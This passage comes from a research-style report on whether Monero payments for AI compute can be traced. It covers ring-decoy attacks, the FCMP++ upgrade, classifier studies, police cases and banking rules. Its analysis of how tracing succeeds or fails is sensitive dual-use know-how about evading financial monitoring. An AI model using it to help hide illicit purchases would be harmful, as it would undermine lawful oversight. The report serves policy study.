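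The standard rule's main fault is that it picks too few young decoys, so it protects people poorly when they spend young outputs. Rucknium warns that the method may overstate how often people spend outputs between 30 minutes and an hour old, because the standard rule has a sudden jump near that range and the method handles it badly. The 23.5 per cent could therefore be a little off, but only a very large error would bring it down to 6.25 per cent.

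Hinteregger and Haslhofer's result is consistent with this, because they tested one fixed guess on an unusual sample from 2018, whereas the MAP decoder uses the whole distribution of ages.

Rucknium then found a better rule that would cut the average success rate to 7.6 per cent, an effective ring size of 13.2 out of the actual 16. Wallets could adopt the rule on their own, but the repository warns that this would probably do more harm than good, because some users would be slow to update and the difference between old and new decoys would itself become a clue. A safe change has to wait for a network upgrade that moves everyone at once, and the next upgrade is supposed to abolish rings altogether. In mid-2026 Monero's *Roadmap* still listed OSPEAD as upcoming.

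The estimate has left Monero users worse off for now, because anyone has been able to use the estimated ages since Rucknium published the documents in 2025, and the standard wallet still chooses decoys by its old rule. Rucknium had reported the problem privately in September 2021.

### What a guess of 1 in 4.2 is worth

According to the Monero post, an attacker who always picks the likeliest real spend will be right in about one of every 4.2 rings on average, but usually won't know which guesses were right. The post compares this to always betting on the favourite in a horse race and rarely finding out who won.

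That is a little too reassuring, because the best guess is more likely to be right in some rings than in others. An observer can work out that a guess has, say, a 46 per cent chance of being right in one ring and a 10 per cent chance in another, and can trust the first more, but still can't confirm either guess from the ledger.

Following coins through several transactions requires a correct guess at every step. If each guess is right 1 time in 4.2 and the errors are independent, the chance of staying on the true path falls quickly:

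| Steps back | Blind guess | Best guess today | Best guess under the improved rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3% | 24% | 7.6% |
| 2 | 0.39% | 5.7% | 0.58% |
| 3 | 0.024% | 1.3% | 0.044% |

If the buyer spends an output that came straight from an exchange, one correct guess traces the purchase back to the exchange's payment, and the exchange may know the buyer's name. Three steps back, the best guess is right about 1 time in 74.

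The errors are probably not independent, though, because the attack's success depends on how long people hold their coins. Suppose half of all spends come from quick spenders, against whom the attack succeeds 40 per cent of the time, and half from slow spenders, against whom it succeeds 7 per cent of the time. The average is still 23.5 per cent. But if every spend on a path comes from the same kind of spender, the average chance of following it for two steps is 8.2 per cent rather than 5.5, and for three steps 3.2 per cent rather than 1.3. Paths like this could occur when somebody moves coins between their own wallets or when one busy service makes several payments in a row.

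Mistakes in the estimated ages would also affect every step at once. If people spend fewer young outputs than Rucknium estimates, each guess is less reliable than the table assumes. The multi-step figures are therefore rough estimates, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor for a three-step trail to be dependable.

The attack can provide a lead for an investigator who already has a suspect. Suppose a compute provider hands over its payment records, and the most likely real spend in one ring is an output that an exchange sent to the suspect. The chance that the suspect's output paid for the compute rises from 1 in 16 to about 1 in 4.2. That may justify a request for the suspect's other records, especially if other evidence already implicates them. Without a suspect, the police might have to investigate about three innocent people for each buyer.

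A typical guess is wrong about three times in four, so it would not meet even the civil standard of proof, "more likely than not", let alone the criminal one. The ten-block error could support a much firmer claim about an individual payment, but only if the payment was made before the user installed the corrected software.

Bulk monitoring looks even worse. Monero.how's *Monero Weekly Roundup* (2026) gives an average of 21,843 transactions a day in the second week of April. Even if each transaction had only one ring, the MAP decoder would produce about 5,100 correct links and 16,700 wrong ones every day, mixed together. Most of the correct links would involve payments unrelated to compute. Monero also hides the amounts, so the monitor could not discard small payments.

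### Replacing rings with FCMP++

FCMP++ would eliminate decoy selection. The name stands for Full-Chain Membership Proofs, with additions that prove the payer's right to spend the output and prevent a second spend. The payer would prove ownership of one output among the more than 150 million on the ledger, instead of one in a ring of 16.

FCMP++ arranges outputs in a tree because a signature listing 150 million of them would be far too long. Software combines each group of outputs into a single value, then combines groups of those values, and repeats this until one value represents the entire ledger. The payer proves that a path leads from some output to that final value, without revealing the output or the path. Each extra level lets the tree cover many times more outputs, so the proof stays fairly short as the ledger grows.

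The observer then has no ring members to weigh by age, but can still improve a blind guess a little by betting on a recent output. If each of the 21,843 daily transactions created two outputs, about 43,700 outputs would be less than a day old. With the invented figure of 40 per cent for spends of that age, and all outputs within the day treated as equally likely, the best guess would be right about once in 110,000 tries. The jump from 16 candidates to 150 million therefore exaggerates the practical gain in privacy, but a guess that succeeds so rarely is still useless to a monitor.

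FCMP++ would also end elimination for new payments, since there would be no rings to compare for overlaps. A mistake in wallet code like the ten-block error could no longer reveal the real spend through the decoys recorded on the ledger. According to the OSPEAD repository, wallets would still use decoys only when a user relies on someone else's computer for ledger data. The decoys would help hide what the wallet is looking for if that computer's operator is spying on the user. The improved age rule could still be useful there.

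The upgrade has taken more than two years of research and testing. TMGM's *Monero Price Forecast* reported the launch of a beta test network in May 2026, and CryptoNewz's *Cardano founder praises massive Monero upgrade years in making* describes it as open to the public and the second live network to test FCMP++. Coins on these networks have no value, so developers can test the software under heavy load and find faults without risking anyone's money.

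A fault in this software's proofs could let people spend coins they don't own or spend the same coins twice, and hidden amounts would make this hard to notice. In *FCMP++ Integration Audit*, j-berman (2026) asked Monero users for 500 XMR, worth about $150,000 at the time, to pay outside experts to examine the code. The audit has three phases, covering the cryptography, the building of the tree and the rules by which the network accepts transactions. Separately, the Monero Research Lab approved $15,000 for the firm Cypher Stack to check that the proof of membership and the proof of the right to spend work safely together.

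The timetable for FCMP++ has been vague. In April 2026, Monero.how reported that the upgrade was on schedule with no further delays. *j-berman full-time development (4 months)* expected the first audit phase to finish before July, but in June the audit's funding page still listed none of the three phases as complete. According to EconoTimes, FCMP++ was still not active on the main network on October 20, 2026, and no report of a launch had followed by early December.

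### Payments already on the ledger

The upgrade will not change transactions already on the ledger. Thousands of computers hold copies of the old rings, and anybody can save a copy today and analyse it in ten years. Möser and colleagues made this point about the early ledger, estimating that weaknesses discovered later might affect more than 200,000 transactions made between July 2016 and February 2017. Developers fixed the ten-block error in 2023, but it still exposes spends made before then.

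An investigator's odds of tracing a compute purchase made today could therefore improve later. A better estimate of how old outputs are when they are spent would make the best guess correct more often, and records seized from an exchange or a wallet could rule out some members of a ring. The developers could also discover another software error. If an owner later spends an old output under FCMP++, that new payment would be much harder to follow, but the rings in which the output had already appeared would not change.

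A large quantum computer would reveal far more about old rings. It could calculate private keys from public addresses, so an observer could compute the key image for all 16 members of a ring and see which one matched the key image in the transaction. Monero.how reports that a 2026 Google paper estimated that breaking this kind of cryptography would take fewer than 500,000 physical qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer), about a twentieth of earlier estimates.

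Nobody has announced a machine of that size. Monero's developers plan to follow FCMP++ with addresses that protect privacy against quantum computers, and later with a fully quantum-resistant protocol, but neither can restore privacy to the old rings.

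## Can classifiers trained on graph features pick out a purchase?

A monitor that cannot follow coins through Monero's rings might still recognise a purchase from the transaction's general characteristics. A graph-feature classifier is a program that tries to do this using numbers, called features, that describe a transaction and its neighbours on the ledger, such as how many outputs the transaction spends, how old they are and what fee it pays. The classifier returns a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the monitor flags every transaction that scores above a chosen threshold.

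Researchers use software to derive the scoring rule from examples instead of writing it by hand. They collect and label transactions whose nature they already know, and the software searches for combinations of features that separate one label from another. A random forest, a popular method, builds many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no tests on the features, and combines their results. The researchers then test the classifier on labelled transactions they kept out of the training and count its mistakes.

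Studies of these classifiers usually report precision, the share of flagged transactions that are of the type sought, and recall, the share of all transactions of that type that the classifier flags. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and is high only if both are high.

### Results on Bitcoin

Much of the research on open ledgers uses data from Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. Weber, Weidele and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-Money Laundering in Bitcoin*, released 203,769 Bitcoin transactions from 2016 and 2017, in 49 snapshots about two weeks apart. Each transaction came with 166 features. Elliptic labelled 21 per cent of the transactions licit and 2 per cent illicit because the sender was a scam, a ransomware group or something similar. The rest had no label.

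Weber and colleagues trained a random forest on the first 34 snapshots and tested it on the last 15. Its precision was 95.6 per cent and its recall was 67 per cent, giving an F1 of 0.788. A graph convolutional network, which combines each transaction's features with those of its neighbours, had an F1 of 0.628.

These scores look promising for a monitor, but the labels describe who sent the money, not what it bought. If an ordinary company had rented compute in breach of an export control, its payment would probably have been labelled licit.

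Every classifier also did badly once criminals' behaviour changed, when a dark market (an online shop for illegal goods) closed at the 43rd snapshot. Retraining the random forest after each snapshot, with the correct labels supplied, did not fix the problem. *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability* (Maganti, 2026) reports results for GraphSAGE, another neural network that uses neighbouring transactions. In one set-up its average F1 was 0.381 over the eight test snapshots before the closure and 0.028 over the seven from the closure onwards.

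A change in the illicit share of labelled transactions can't fully explain the classifier's low F1. Maganti blames the share's fall from 11.1 to 1.8 per cent between one snapshot and the next, while the classifier kept its old threshold. But by the last snapshot the share had risen to 11.8 per cent, and the F1 was still only 0.027. The criminals who remained were probably paying in ways the training examples didn't cover.

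Even the scores from before the closure were too high. Šafář, Pluskal and colleagues (2026), in *The Enemy of Reproducibility is Opacity*, worked out what most of Elliptic's anonymised features measure. Of the 94 features that Elliptic had described as local to the transaction, 73 actually summarise the histories of the addresses involved, such as how much each had received and how long it had been active. Elliptic calculated these histories after the test period had ended, so they include information that a real monitor would not yet have had. Many addresses also appear in both the training and the test data, so a classifier could score well just by recognising them.

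Liang, Trimborn and van Giersbergen (2026), in *Revisiting Elliptic++ for Bitcoin Forensics*, measured the effect of a similar problem in Elliptic++, an extension that labels 265,354 addresses. A random forest scored an F1 of 0.846 on the published split between training and test data, which mixes time periods. When they trained it on addresses that first appeared by March 18, 2017, and tested it on later ones, the F1 fell to 0.291, with 41 per cent precision and 23 per cent recall. Logistic regression, a much simpler method that adds up weighted features, did about as well.

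The threshold for flagging a transaction is also hard to set. Bhatt and Sharma (2026), in *Algorithmic Compliance and Regulatory Loss in Digital Assets*, simulated a monitor that regularly retrains on recent Elliptic data, and assumed that a missed crime causes ten times the loss of a false alarm. In the average period, the monitor's losses were about twice what they would have been with the best threshold in hindsight. Updating the threshold using data from the latest two to seven periods did not close the gap.

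Bhatt and Sharma also looked at the 1 per cent of transactions with the highest scores. In a random test sample, 82 per cent of these were illicit, but in a test on later transactions, only 43 per cent were. Even 43 per cent may be too high, because Bhatt and Sharma assumed that Elliptic's features contained no later information, but Šafář and colleagues found that the features do.

### The inputs that survive on Monero

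All these results come from a ledger where amounts and links are visible. A classifier for Monero has much less to work with:

| Input | On Bitcoin | On Monero |
|---|---|---|
| Number of outputs spent and created | Visible | Visible |
| Fee and approximate time | Visible | Visible |
| Amounts | Visible | Hidden |
| History of the payer's and payee's addresses | Visible if they reuse addresses | None, because every output has a new address |
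| Age of the output being spent | Exact | One of the 16 ages in the ring |
| Link to the previous transaction | Certain | One of up to 16 possible links |

The missing address histories are probably the biggest loss. Maganti compared three kinds of classifier and found that feature 52 was the most or second most useful in each. Judging by its place in the list, this feature is one of the address histories that Šafář and colleagues identified.

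Elliptic's later data set, Elliptic2, depends even more on knowing which addresses have the same owner. *The Shape of Money Laundering* (Bellei, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced it to help classifiers recognise laundering from patterns of payments between groups of addresses. It contains 49 million such groups. Nobody can build an equivalent for Monero without first working out which outputs share an owner.

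Losing the links may matter less than expected, since they helped classifiers little on Bitcoin. When Maganti replaced the real links in Elliptic's data with random ones, GraphSAGE's F1 rose from 0.290 to 0.380. Liang and colleagues cite another re-evaluation, by Khaleghpour and McKinney, in which features based only on the graph's shape up to the date in question had an average precision of 0.05. These results are not encouraging for Monero monitoring, because graph shape makes up much of the data that remains.

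Rings also add false links to the transaction graph. Venturi and colleagues gave their Monero classifier the number of rings and outputs in each transaction, the fee, the ages of the ring members, and similar figures for transactions up to two steps later. Because an output typically appears in about 16 rings, a purchase with two outputs can link to 32 transactions at the first step, of which at most two actually spend those outputs.

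These later transactions also take time to appear, so a monitor that needs them can't flag a purchase on the day it happens. FCMP++ would remove the ring ages and the possible links, leaving little besides the counts, the fee and the time.

### Real spends, wallets and purposes

Researchers have used classifiers on Monero for quite different tasks. Guessing the real spend in a ring, recognising the wallet software that built a transaction and recognising what a payment was for are separate problems, and a good score on one is little evidence of how well a classifier would do on the others.

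In *Simulated Blockchains for Machine Learning Traceability and Transaction Values* (2020), Borggren, Kim and colleagues tested several tasks on private copies of Monero. They simulated 10 or 50 users who paid each other on preset schedules, so they knew the true details of every transaction. Their classifiers found the real spend in 19 to 33 per cent of rings. Random guessing would succeed about 9 per cent of the time in a ring of 11, the size in their printed example.

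The classifiers could identify individual users only in the smaller economies. With 10 users, they were right 40 to 43 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent for blind guessing. With 50 users, they were right 2 to 5 per cent of the time, against 2 per cent. The researchers suggest that users in the larger economies behaved too much alike and that delays disrupted their schedules. Still, real Monero has far more than 50 users, so the drop in accuracy is discouraging. The researchers also failed to recover the hidden amounts, because their models did worse than always guessing the average.

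Wallet software can be much easier to recognise than a purchase, because it sets the fee, and the fee is public. At least eight wallets were not ready for Monero's August 2022 upgrade and temporarily stopped working. *Monero Nonstandard Fees* reports that almost all transactions had standard fees until those wallets returned. Exodus Desktop used unusual fees until an update on October 10, 2023, according to the advisory *Exodus Desktop Monero users, update to latest version for privacy fix*. An unusual fee can suggest which wallet software a buyer used, but people use the same software for all sorts of payments, and one update can remove the clue.

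A compute monitor needs to recognise what a payment was for, and no published study seems to have attempted this for compute on Monero. The nearest work is on recognising particular parties. Borggren and colleagues looked for payments by ShapeShift, an exchange whose public data feed had revealed its transactions. Their data covered about 1.7 million Monero transactions, including 20,000 in which ShapeShift converted customers' money into Monero. Their classifier found 94 per cent of these, but only 5 per cent of the transactions it flagged were correct matches. It flagged about a fifth of all the transactions, roughly 19,000 correctly and about 350,000 wrongly.

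ShapeShift was also an easier target than a compute provider would be. It sent the payments itself, presumably with the same software each time, and at its peak in 2018 it accounted for more than 4 per cent of Monero's transactions. The best clue was the number of rings in a transaction, which depends on how many outputs the sender spends. A compute provider receives payments, and each customer's wallet builds its own transaction, so the customers may have nothing visible in common.

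A classifier might detect the provider's own spending more easily than a customer's purchase. A seller that receives hundreds of small payments will sometimes spend many of them together, and a transaction with dozens of inputs stands out. But miners and other merchants do this too, and finding the provider's spending would not identify its customers.

Venturi and colleagues came closest to identifying what a transaction was for. They trained a random forest on 19 transactions from 2017 that an earlier investigation had linked to laundering the proceeds of the WannaCry ransomware attack, along with 150 random transactions from the same three months. The classifier had a precision of 100 per cent and a recall of 75 per cent.

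These percentages come from very few transactions. Venturi and colleagues kept about a fifth of the data for testing, so the classifier probably found three out of four WannaCry transactions and raised no false alarms among about 30 others. A classifier with a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent would also raise none in a test that small about one time in 25.

The 19 transactions also took place on only three days, so the training and test data probably both included payments from the same batch. Eight of them brought money into Monero through ShapeShift, which presumably built those transactions itself. The classifier may therefore have partly recognised ShapeShift, or one day's batch of payments, rather than money laundering. Venturi and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small and may not represent other crimes, and they describe the work as a first partial step.

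### The shortage of labels

Labeled examples are scarce because the Monero ledger has provided almost no ground truth since the easy tracing of the early years ended in 2017. Even the early traced transactions show only which output somebody spent, not why.

OSPEAD estimated the ages of real spends without labels, although according to the Monero post, some earlier papers had doubted that anonymised data alone would allow a reliable estimate. OSPEAD could subtract the decoys because their pattern was known. Nobody has a comparable description of payments for things other than compute, so the same method would not isolate compute purchases.

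Researchers can create their own labels instead. In a study funded by MAGIC Grants (2022), a researcher known as ACK-J made Monero transactions with various spending patterns and tested AI models on the transactions' rings. The labels in such a study are certain, but the researcher invents the spending patterns. Borggren and colleagues suggest wallets recovered in criminal investigations as another source of labels. These wallets contain real behaviour, but only from people the police have caught.

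The best source of training examples would probably be compute providers. A government could ask sellers that accept Monero to list the payments they have received. But customers of a cooperative provider may behave quite differently from people who are evading a rule, and would probably choose another seller if they knew about the list. The list would also make a classifier unnecessary for that provider's own sales, so the classifier would be useful only for finding sales by other providers, where nobody could easily check its results.

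### A few purchases among thousands of payments

Even a very good classifier would mostly flag other payments, because compute purchases are presumably a tiny fraction of Monero payments. Suppose, as an invented example, that 5 of Monero's 25,000 daily transactions are compute purchases, and that a classifier catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else. On an average day it would flag 4.5 compute purchases and about 250 other payments, so about 1.8 per cent of the payments it flags would be compute purchases.

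Real Monero traffic in 2026 is close enough to the invented figure that the result hardly changes. *Monero Network Stats (2026)*, a personal web page, gives about 30,000 transactions a day, with a range of 20,000 to 40,000, while Monero.how gives an average of 21,843 for April.

| Transactions a day | Purchases flagged | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21,843 | 4.5 | 218 | 2.0% |
| 25,000 (invented) | 4.5 | 250 | 1.8% |
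| 30,000 | 4.5 | 300 | 1.5% |

Most compute purchases are also legal. If one of the five daily purchases broke a rule, the monitor would catch on average 0.9 unauthorised purchases a day among about 300 flags, a precision of 0.3 per cent.

The assumed false-alarm rate of 1 per cent is also optimistic. The ShapeShift classifier wrongly flagged about 20 per cent of other transactions. At 30,000 transactions a day, that rate would produce more than 6,000 false flags daily.

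Monitoring can be useful even when its precision is low. Weber and colleagues report false positive rates above 90 per cent in the anti-money-laundering industry, and banks still monitor transactions. A team could review 300 flags a day if it had a quick way to dismiss the innocent ones. On Monero, the flagged transaction shows no name, amount or payee, so the reviewer has little more information than the classifier had. Several flags on one buyer's payments would normally strengthen the case, but the ledger doesn't show that the payments came from the same buyer.

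At 30,000 transactions a day, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 1 in 6,700 ordinary payments if half of its flags were to be correct. To be reasonably confident that it was that accurate, researchers would need to test it on about 20,000 payments labelled as not for compute and get no false alarms. Venturi and colleagues' test included only about 30 ordinary transactions, which were picked at random and assumed to be innocent.

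Precision improves greatly if other evidence narrows the search first. Suppose investigators have 100 candidate transactions and good reason to think that 5 are compute purchases. The same invented classifier would flag, on average, 4.5 of the purchases and about one other payment, so its precision would be 83 per cent. But investigators would probably have to look outside the ledger to find those 100 candidates.

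## How have investigators traced Monero payments in practice?

Police have arrested people suspected of paying in Monero, and in the strongest recent case they credit their own tracing method. In July 2026 Kripos, Norway's national criminal investigation service, announced the arrest of 28 men in seven countries. It suspects them of using Monero to buy access to forums that offered videos of child sexual abuse. The forums were on the dark web, which people reach through anonymity software such as Tor.

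### The Kripos operation

According to OCCRP's *Seven-Country Operation Nets 28 Child Abuse Suspects* (2026), the operation ran from late May to mid-June in Canada, Czechia, Germany, Norway, Poland, Sweden and Switzerland. Kripos led it, and Europol, the EU's police agency, coordinated it. NRK's *Kripos* (2026) reports that the police used a method Kripos had developed for tracing Monero, and expected more arrests because the case had many suspects.

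*Norway police says 28 arrested in countries including Canada*, an AFP report published by CP24, says that Kripos developed the method in 2025 to trace the use of Monero "in specific cases". That phrase is the most informative public statement about the method's reach. It could mean that the method works only under certain conditions, or merely that Kripos uses it only when it has a case to investigate.

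Accounts also differ on how much the tracing contributed. TU.no's *Én nordmann blant 28 pågrepne i internasjonal politiaksjon*, a Norwegian news agency story based on the Kripos press release, says tracing the currency made it possible to identify the suspects. World Border Congress' *28 arrests in international strike against child sexual exploitation*, which appears to reproduce Europol's announcement, says only that the method "helped", and that it also led to two sellers of the material.

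None of these accounts explains how the method works, what data it needs or how often it points to the wrong person. They also don't give the number of payments Kripos tried to trace, so the success rate is unknown. Even if most leads were wrong, police could have made 28 sound arrests by checking each lead against other evidence. For example, the best guess from the ages of ring members is right about 1 time in 4.2. If its leads were no more accurate than that, Kripos would have needed about 118 to get 28 right ones, and the other 90 would have pointed to the wrong output.

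Investigators could check their leads against the more than 460 items that officers seized, including electronic devices and crypto wallets. A wallet normally keeps a record of its owner's payments, so searching it can confirm or refute a lead that was only probable beforehand. The suspects had not yet stood trial when Kripos made its announcement, and the arrested Norwegian man was still under investigation.

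### What the ledger could not have supplied

Monero's one-time addresses hide which transactions paid a forum. Unless Kripos has broken the cryptography behind them, which nobody has suggested, it must have learned from another source which payments to examine. It could have bought access itself, seized a server or obtained a seller's records.

The ledger also contains no names. To arrest somebody, police have to link the coins to a person, usually through records from an exchange, an internet provider or a seized device. Evidence from outside the ledger probably gave investigators the start of the trail and almost certainly gave them the end, though the method they used to trace the coins in between may have been impressive.

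Norwegian prosecutors have described the kind of work that could give investigators a starting point. Det nasjonale statsadvokatembetet's *Inspeksjon av Seksjon for seksuelle overgrep mot barn* (2026) reports on a September 2025 inspection of Kripos's child abuse section. The inspection probably covered the team behind the operation, because Terje Nedrebø Michelsen, the police prosecutor who spoke for Kripos about the arrests, attended it.

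The section told the inspectors that covert police presence in abuse forums was very important and that more of it would solve more cases. It had worked hard to strengthen its undercover capacity. One of its three large projects dealt with forum members and people who share abuse material, and had produced twelve investigations in Norway in 2024 and 2025. Norwegian contributions had also led to nearly 200 packages of information about European citizens. That figure covers more than one project, and no public source connects the packages with Monero, so it can't replace the missing count of leads.

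The child abuse section at Kripos described suspicious transactions as an important starting point for child abuse cases. Økokrim, Norway's economic crime unit, handles reports of such transactions. In the same year that Kripos developed a way to trace Monero, the section asked for its own access to these reports so that it could follow them up faster.

A compute investigation modelled on this operation would need a similar starting point, such as a seller already under suspicion. Investigators would also have to show that the purchase broke a rule, because paying a compute provider is normally legal. Paying for access to an abuse forum is itself strong evidence of a crime, so tracing that payment provides most of the case.

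### Earlier cases

The best-known European case is the extortion of Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company. A hacker stole its patient records and demanded payment in cryptocurrency. Cryptonews' *Crypto Forensics Breakthrough* reports that prosecutors presented evidence from cryptocurrency tracing at the trial in January 2024.

Finnish investigators claimed less than the headlines suggested. According to Protos' *Did law enforcement in Finland crack Monero’s privacy technologies?*, they concluded that it was "very likely" that somebody had sent Monero to the exchange Binance in a series of transactions connected with the crime. They did not disclose their method. An analysis of rings would produce a judgement of probability like this one, but investigators could also reach it by comparing an exchange's records with what they already knew about the money.

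The trail reportedly ended at Binance, which matters because an exchange can hold the name, amounts and dates that the ledger lacks. The extortionist had also accidentally published files from their own server along with patient records. Those files gave police leads that did not depend on tracing payments, and they were probably more important to the case than the Monero analysis.

Norwegian police had tried to trace Monero before 2025. ForkLog's *Norwegian police will attempt to track Monero and Dash transactions* describes an effort by Kripos's National Cyber Crime Centre to find the missing wife of the millionaire Tom Hagen. A police prosecutor called privacy-focused cryptocurrencies the "biggest challenge" for investigations and declined to say what the police had achieved.

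People arguing about Monero often cite two other cases. In 2020, the US tax agency hired private firms to develop tools for tracing it. The contracts show that the agency wanted such tools, and perhaps that it lacked good ones, but not that the tools worked. In 2024, Japanese police arrested members of a fraud group, and press reports credited an analysis of Monero transactions. As with the Norwegian arrests, there is no public error rate for that analysis.

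| Case | Reported result of tracing Monero | Likely source of the decisive evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Kripos and Europol, 2026 | Helped to identify 28 arrested men and two alleged sellers | Tracing, according to police, plus undisclosed information from outside the ledger |
| Vastaamo, Finland | Coins "very likely" went to Binance | Probably the extortionist's own mistakes, with exchange records in support |
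| Hagen, Norway | None disclosed | None disclosed |
| Japan, 2024 | Contributed to arrests, according to press reports | Unclear |
| US tax agency, 2020 | None, because these were development contracts | Not applicable |

The cases in the table are also a biased sample, because police announce arrests but rarely announce failed attempts to trace a payment. Nobody outside the police knows how many investigations ended when the money went into Monero.

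### Evidence from the network

Investigators can also look for the computer that sent a payment. Some Monero users run a node, a computer that keeps its own copy of the ledger and passes transactions on, and connect it through Tor to hide its location. *Deanonymizing Monero Transactions in Tor Network* presents ProxyMark, a technique for identifying transactions that began at such nodes and linking them to the nodes' locations. The researchers reported that it worked in tests on the live Tor network, Monero's main network and a test network.

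The finding applies to people who run a node over Tor, and it does not show what a payment was for. An observer also has to be watching when the user sends the transaction, because there is no public archive of the network traffic. For a compute purchase, such evidence would therefore be most useful to investigators who already suspected someone and expected another payment.

The first version of the paper appeared on July 9, 2026, a day after news of the Norwegian arrests. There is no public evidence that Kripos used the same technique.

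### Checking a suspect and searching for one

Like a classifier, a tracing method is much more reliable when other evidence has already narrowed the search. Suppose a method wrongly links 1 per cent of innocent people to a payment. It would seldom implicate an innocent person among ten suspects, but applied to all 50,000 customers of an exchange, it would implicate about 500. Police can check the results for a few suspects by searching their homes, but searching 500 homes would be impractical and, in most legal systems, probably unlawful on such weak evidence.

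The Kripos operation seems to fall between these two extremes. The police apparently didn't know who the men were until they traced the payments, but they were interested in particular forums, so they could ignore almost all of Monero's traffic. This is a more encouraging model for a compute monitor than the Vastaamo case, because a regulator might well suspect a particular seller without knowing its customers.

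The value of tracing would depend on the seller's customers. If a company dealt mainly with barred customers, nearly every buyer investigators traced would be worth questioning. But if only one customer in a thousand broke a rule, even perfect tracing would give investigators 999 lawful customers for each unlawful one, and they would need another way to identify the one who broke the rule.

No public case involves investigators scanning all Monero payments to find unknown buyers of any product or service. The phrase "in specific cases" also gives no reason to think that Kripos can do this.

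### Is Monero traceable in practice?

One reading of the record is that Monero is traceable. Police in two countries say they have followed Monero payments, and police in the Norwegian operation say this led them to people in seven countries. Even if the police also needed an exchange's records, that might not reassure a buyer who relies on a ring of 16 for protection, because police often have such records and the buyer can't know which other parts of the trail they hold.

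Investigators' secrecy is also weaker evidence of failure than it may seem. If Kripos had found a serious flaw in Monero, it would have good reason not to disclose the flaw, since the developers would then fix it. The Finnish police had the same incentive in the Vastaamo case.

These successes may instead have depended on evidence from outside the ledger, with the ledger mostly helping police connect facts they already had. Published research supports this view, since exact elimination finds very little in recent rings and guesses based on age quickly become unreliable over several steps. In 2026, after Kripos had developed its method, an article in the Austrian interior ministry's journal still described privacy coins such as Monero and Zcash as especially challenging for investigators (BMI, 2026).

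CryptoSlate's *European law authorities raise concerns over privacy coins* summarises a report in which European law enforcement agencies said they could recover funds only from custodial wallets, where a company holds the keys, and only with the help of exchanges and other service providers. Seizing coins is a different task from tracing them, but both are much easier when a company knows the customer.

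Tracing companies are unreliable judges of how well Monero can be traced because they sell tracing services. TRM Labs' *The Rise of Monero* ends by offering government agencies help with "investigative leads" in certain situations. The same article says that the overall effectiveness of the known clues "has diminished significantly" as Monero has improved. This statement deserves more weight than the offer because it gives customers a reason not to buy. Even so, a firm with a secret tracing method might want Monero users to believe it.

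The public evidence better supports the explanation that gives more credit to outside information. It accounts for all the known cases without assuming a secret breakthrough, and because payee addresses are hidden, investigators practically need some outside information to start. Kripos may still have made a breakthrough in the middle of the trail that lets it choose among ring members much more accurately than published methods can, but the arrests alone aren't enough to tell.

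A blind test could measure how accurately the police or a tracing firm can trace Monero payments. An independent group would make several hundred payments and record who paid whom. It would give the tracer the starting information available in a real case but keep the answers secret, then count correct links, wrong links and payments for which the tracer offered no answer. The group should repeat the test without exchange records to measure how much the ledger contributes by itself.

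Showing that a tracing method has a low error rate takes many test payments. If a method got all 28 test cases right, its true error rate could still be about 10 per cent, because a method with that error rate would get a perfect score about one time in twenty. It would take about 300 cases without a mistake to show with similar confidence that the error rate was below 1 per cent. Even a 1 per cent error rate would be too high for scanning all of Monero's daily traffic.

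Court proceedings could supply some of the same information. Defence lawyers in the Norwegian cases may ask how many leads the method produced, how many proved wrong and what the police knew before they used it. The answers would be more useful than a conviction, because a court could convict on the contents of a seized computer without deciding whether the tracing was reliable.

Monero's planned FCMP++ upgrade would provide another test, since it will remove rings from new payments. If police kept identifying payers at the same rate after the upgrade, their method could hardly depend on telling real spends from decoys. If they could no longer identify who made new payments, the rings had probably revealed more than published research has found.

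## Where does the comparison with bank payments fail?

The Monero investigations that police have described seem to have relied heavily on records that exchanges and other companies kept. Banks keep such records for every payment, which is why people who want to monitor compute purchases use banking as their model.

Banks verify who owns each account and are legally required to look for suspicious payments. Each transfer carries the names of the payer and payee, and the bank can stop the payment or freeze the account. A direct payment between Monero wallets has none of these features, but some apply if the coins pass through a regulated exchange.

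### How the law makes a bank look

*Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), a European Union anti-money-laundering law, will apply from July 10, 2027. Under this law, a bank that suspects a payment involves the proceeds of crime or terrorist financing must report it to the national financial intelligence unit and delay the payment. If the unit sends no contrary instructions within three working days, the bank may go ahead after assessing the risk. It must not tell the customer about the report. It must also keep identity documents and payment records for five years after the customer leaves, and authorities can extend this by up to five years in a particular case.

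These duties don't suit compute well. A company can break an export control with money it earned honestly, so a bank looking for the proceeds of crime may find nothing wrong with that money.

### A direct payment in Monero

In the earlier example, the buyer sends 72 coins from a wallet on their own computer to the compute provider's wallet. Wallet software creates the keys without asking for a name. The people whose computers check the transaction have no customers and no duty to report anything. No message naming the sender and recipient accompanies the payment. Nobody can freeze the coins, because spending them requires only the private key.

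The Financial Action Task Force (FATF, 2026), which sets international standards against money laundering, calls it a "structural gap" that no company is responsible for reporting direct transfers between private wallets. Of the 66 jurisdictions that gave FATF a risk rating for these transfers, 58 rated the risk high. But only 31 of 133 jurisdictions said they collect data on the transfers to assess the risk, so many of the ratings are probably based on little data.

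Bitcoin has the same gap, but investigators can use its public ledger instead. Stablecoin issuers, who tie their coins' value to a currency such as the dollar, can even freeze funds as a bank can. FATF describes an issuer freezing more than $29 million in a wallet linked to a Cambodian financial group. Monero has no issuer to freeze funds, and its ledger is a poor substitute for a bank's records.

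### A payment through an exchange

Crypto exchanges in the EU now have most of a bank's anti-money-laundering duties. According to Transparency International EU (2026), the bloc's latest package of rules requires them to check customers, monitor transactions and report suspicions, with extra controls on transfers that involve a customer's own wallet.

If the buyer withdrew the 50 and 30 coins from such an exchange, the exchange knows the buyer's name, the amounts and the dates. It could also have refused the withdrawals. But it knows nothing about the buyer's later 72-coin payment.

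The exchange would learn more if the buyer asked it to send coins straight to the provider, because it would need the provider's address. If the provider gives every customer the same address, an exchange with a list of compute sellers' addresses could recognise the payment.

A provider that sells its Monero through a regulated exchange has to identify itself, and the exchange sees how much it sells. The exchange still can't tell which customers the coins came from, because it sees only rings on the ledger.

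The travel rule, a FATF standard, can also supply the missing message. It requires exchanges and similar companies to obtain and keep information about the payer and payee, and to pass it on immediately when they transfer crypto. The European Union's version also requires companies to give the information to the authorities on request.

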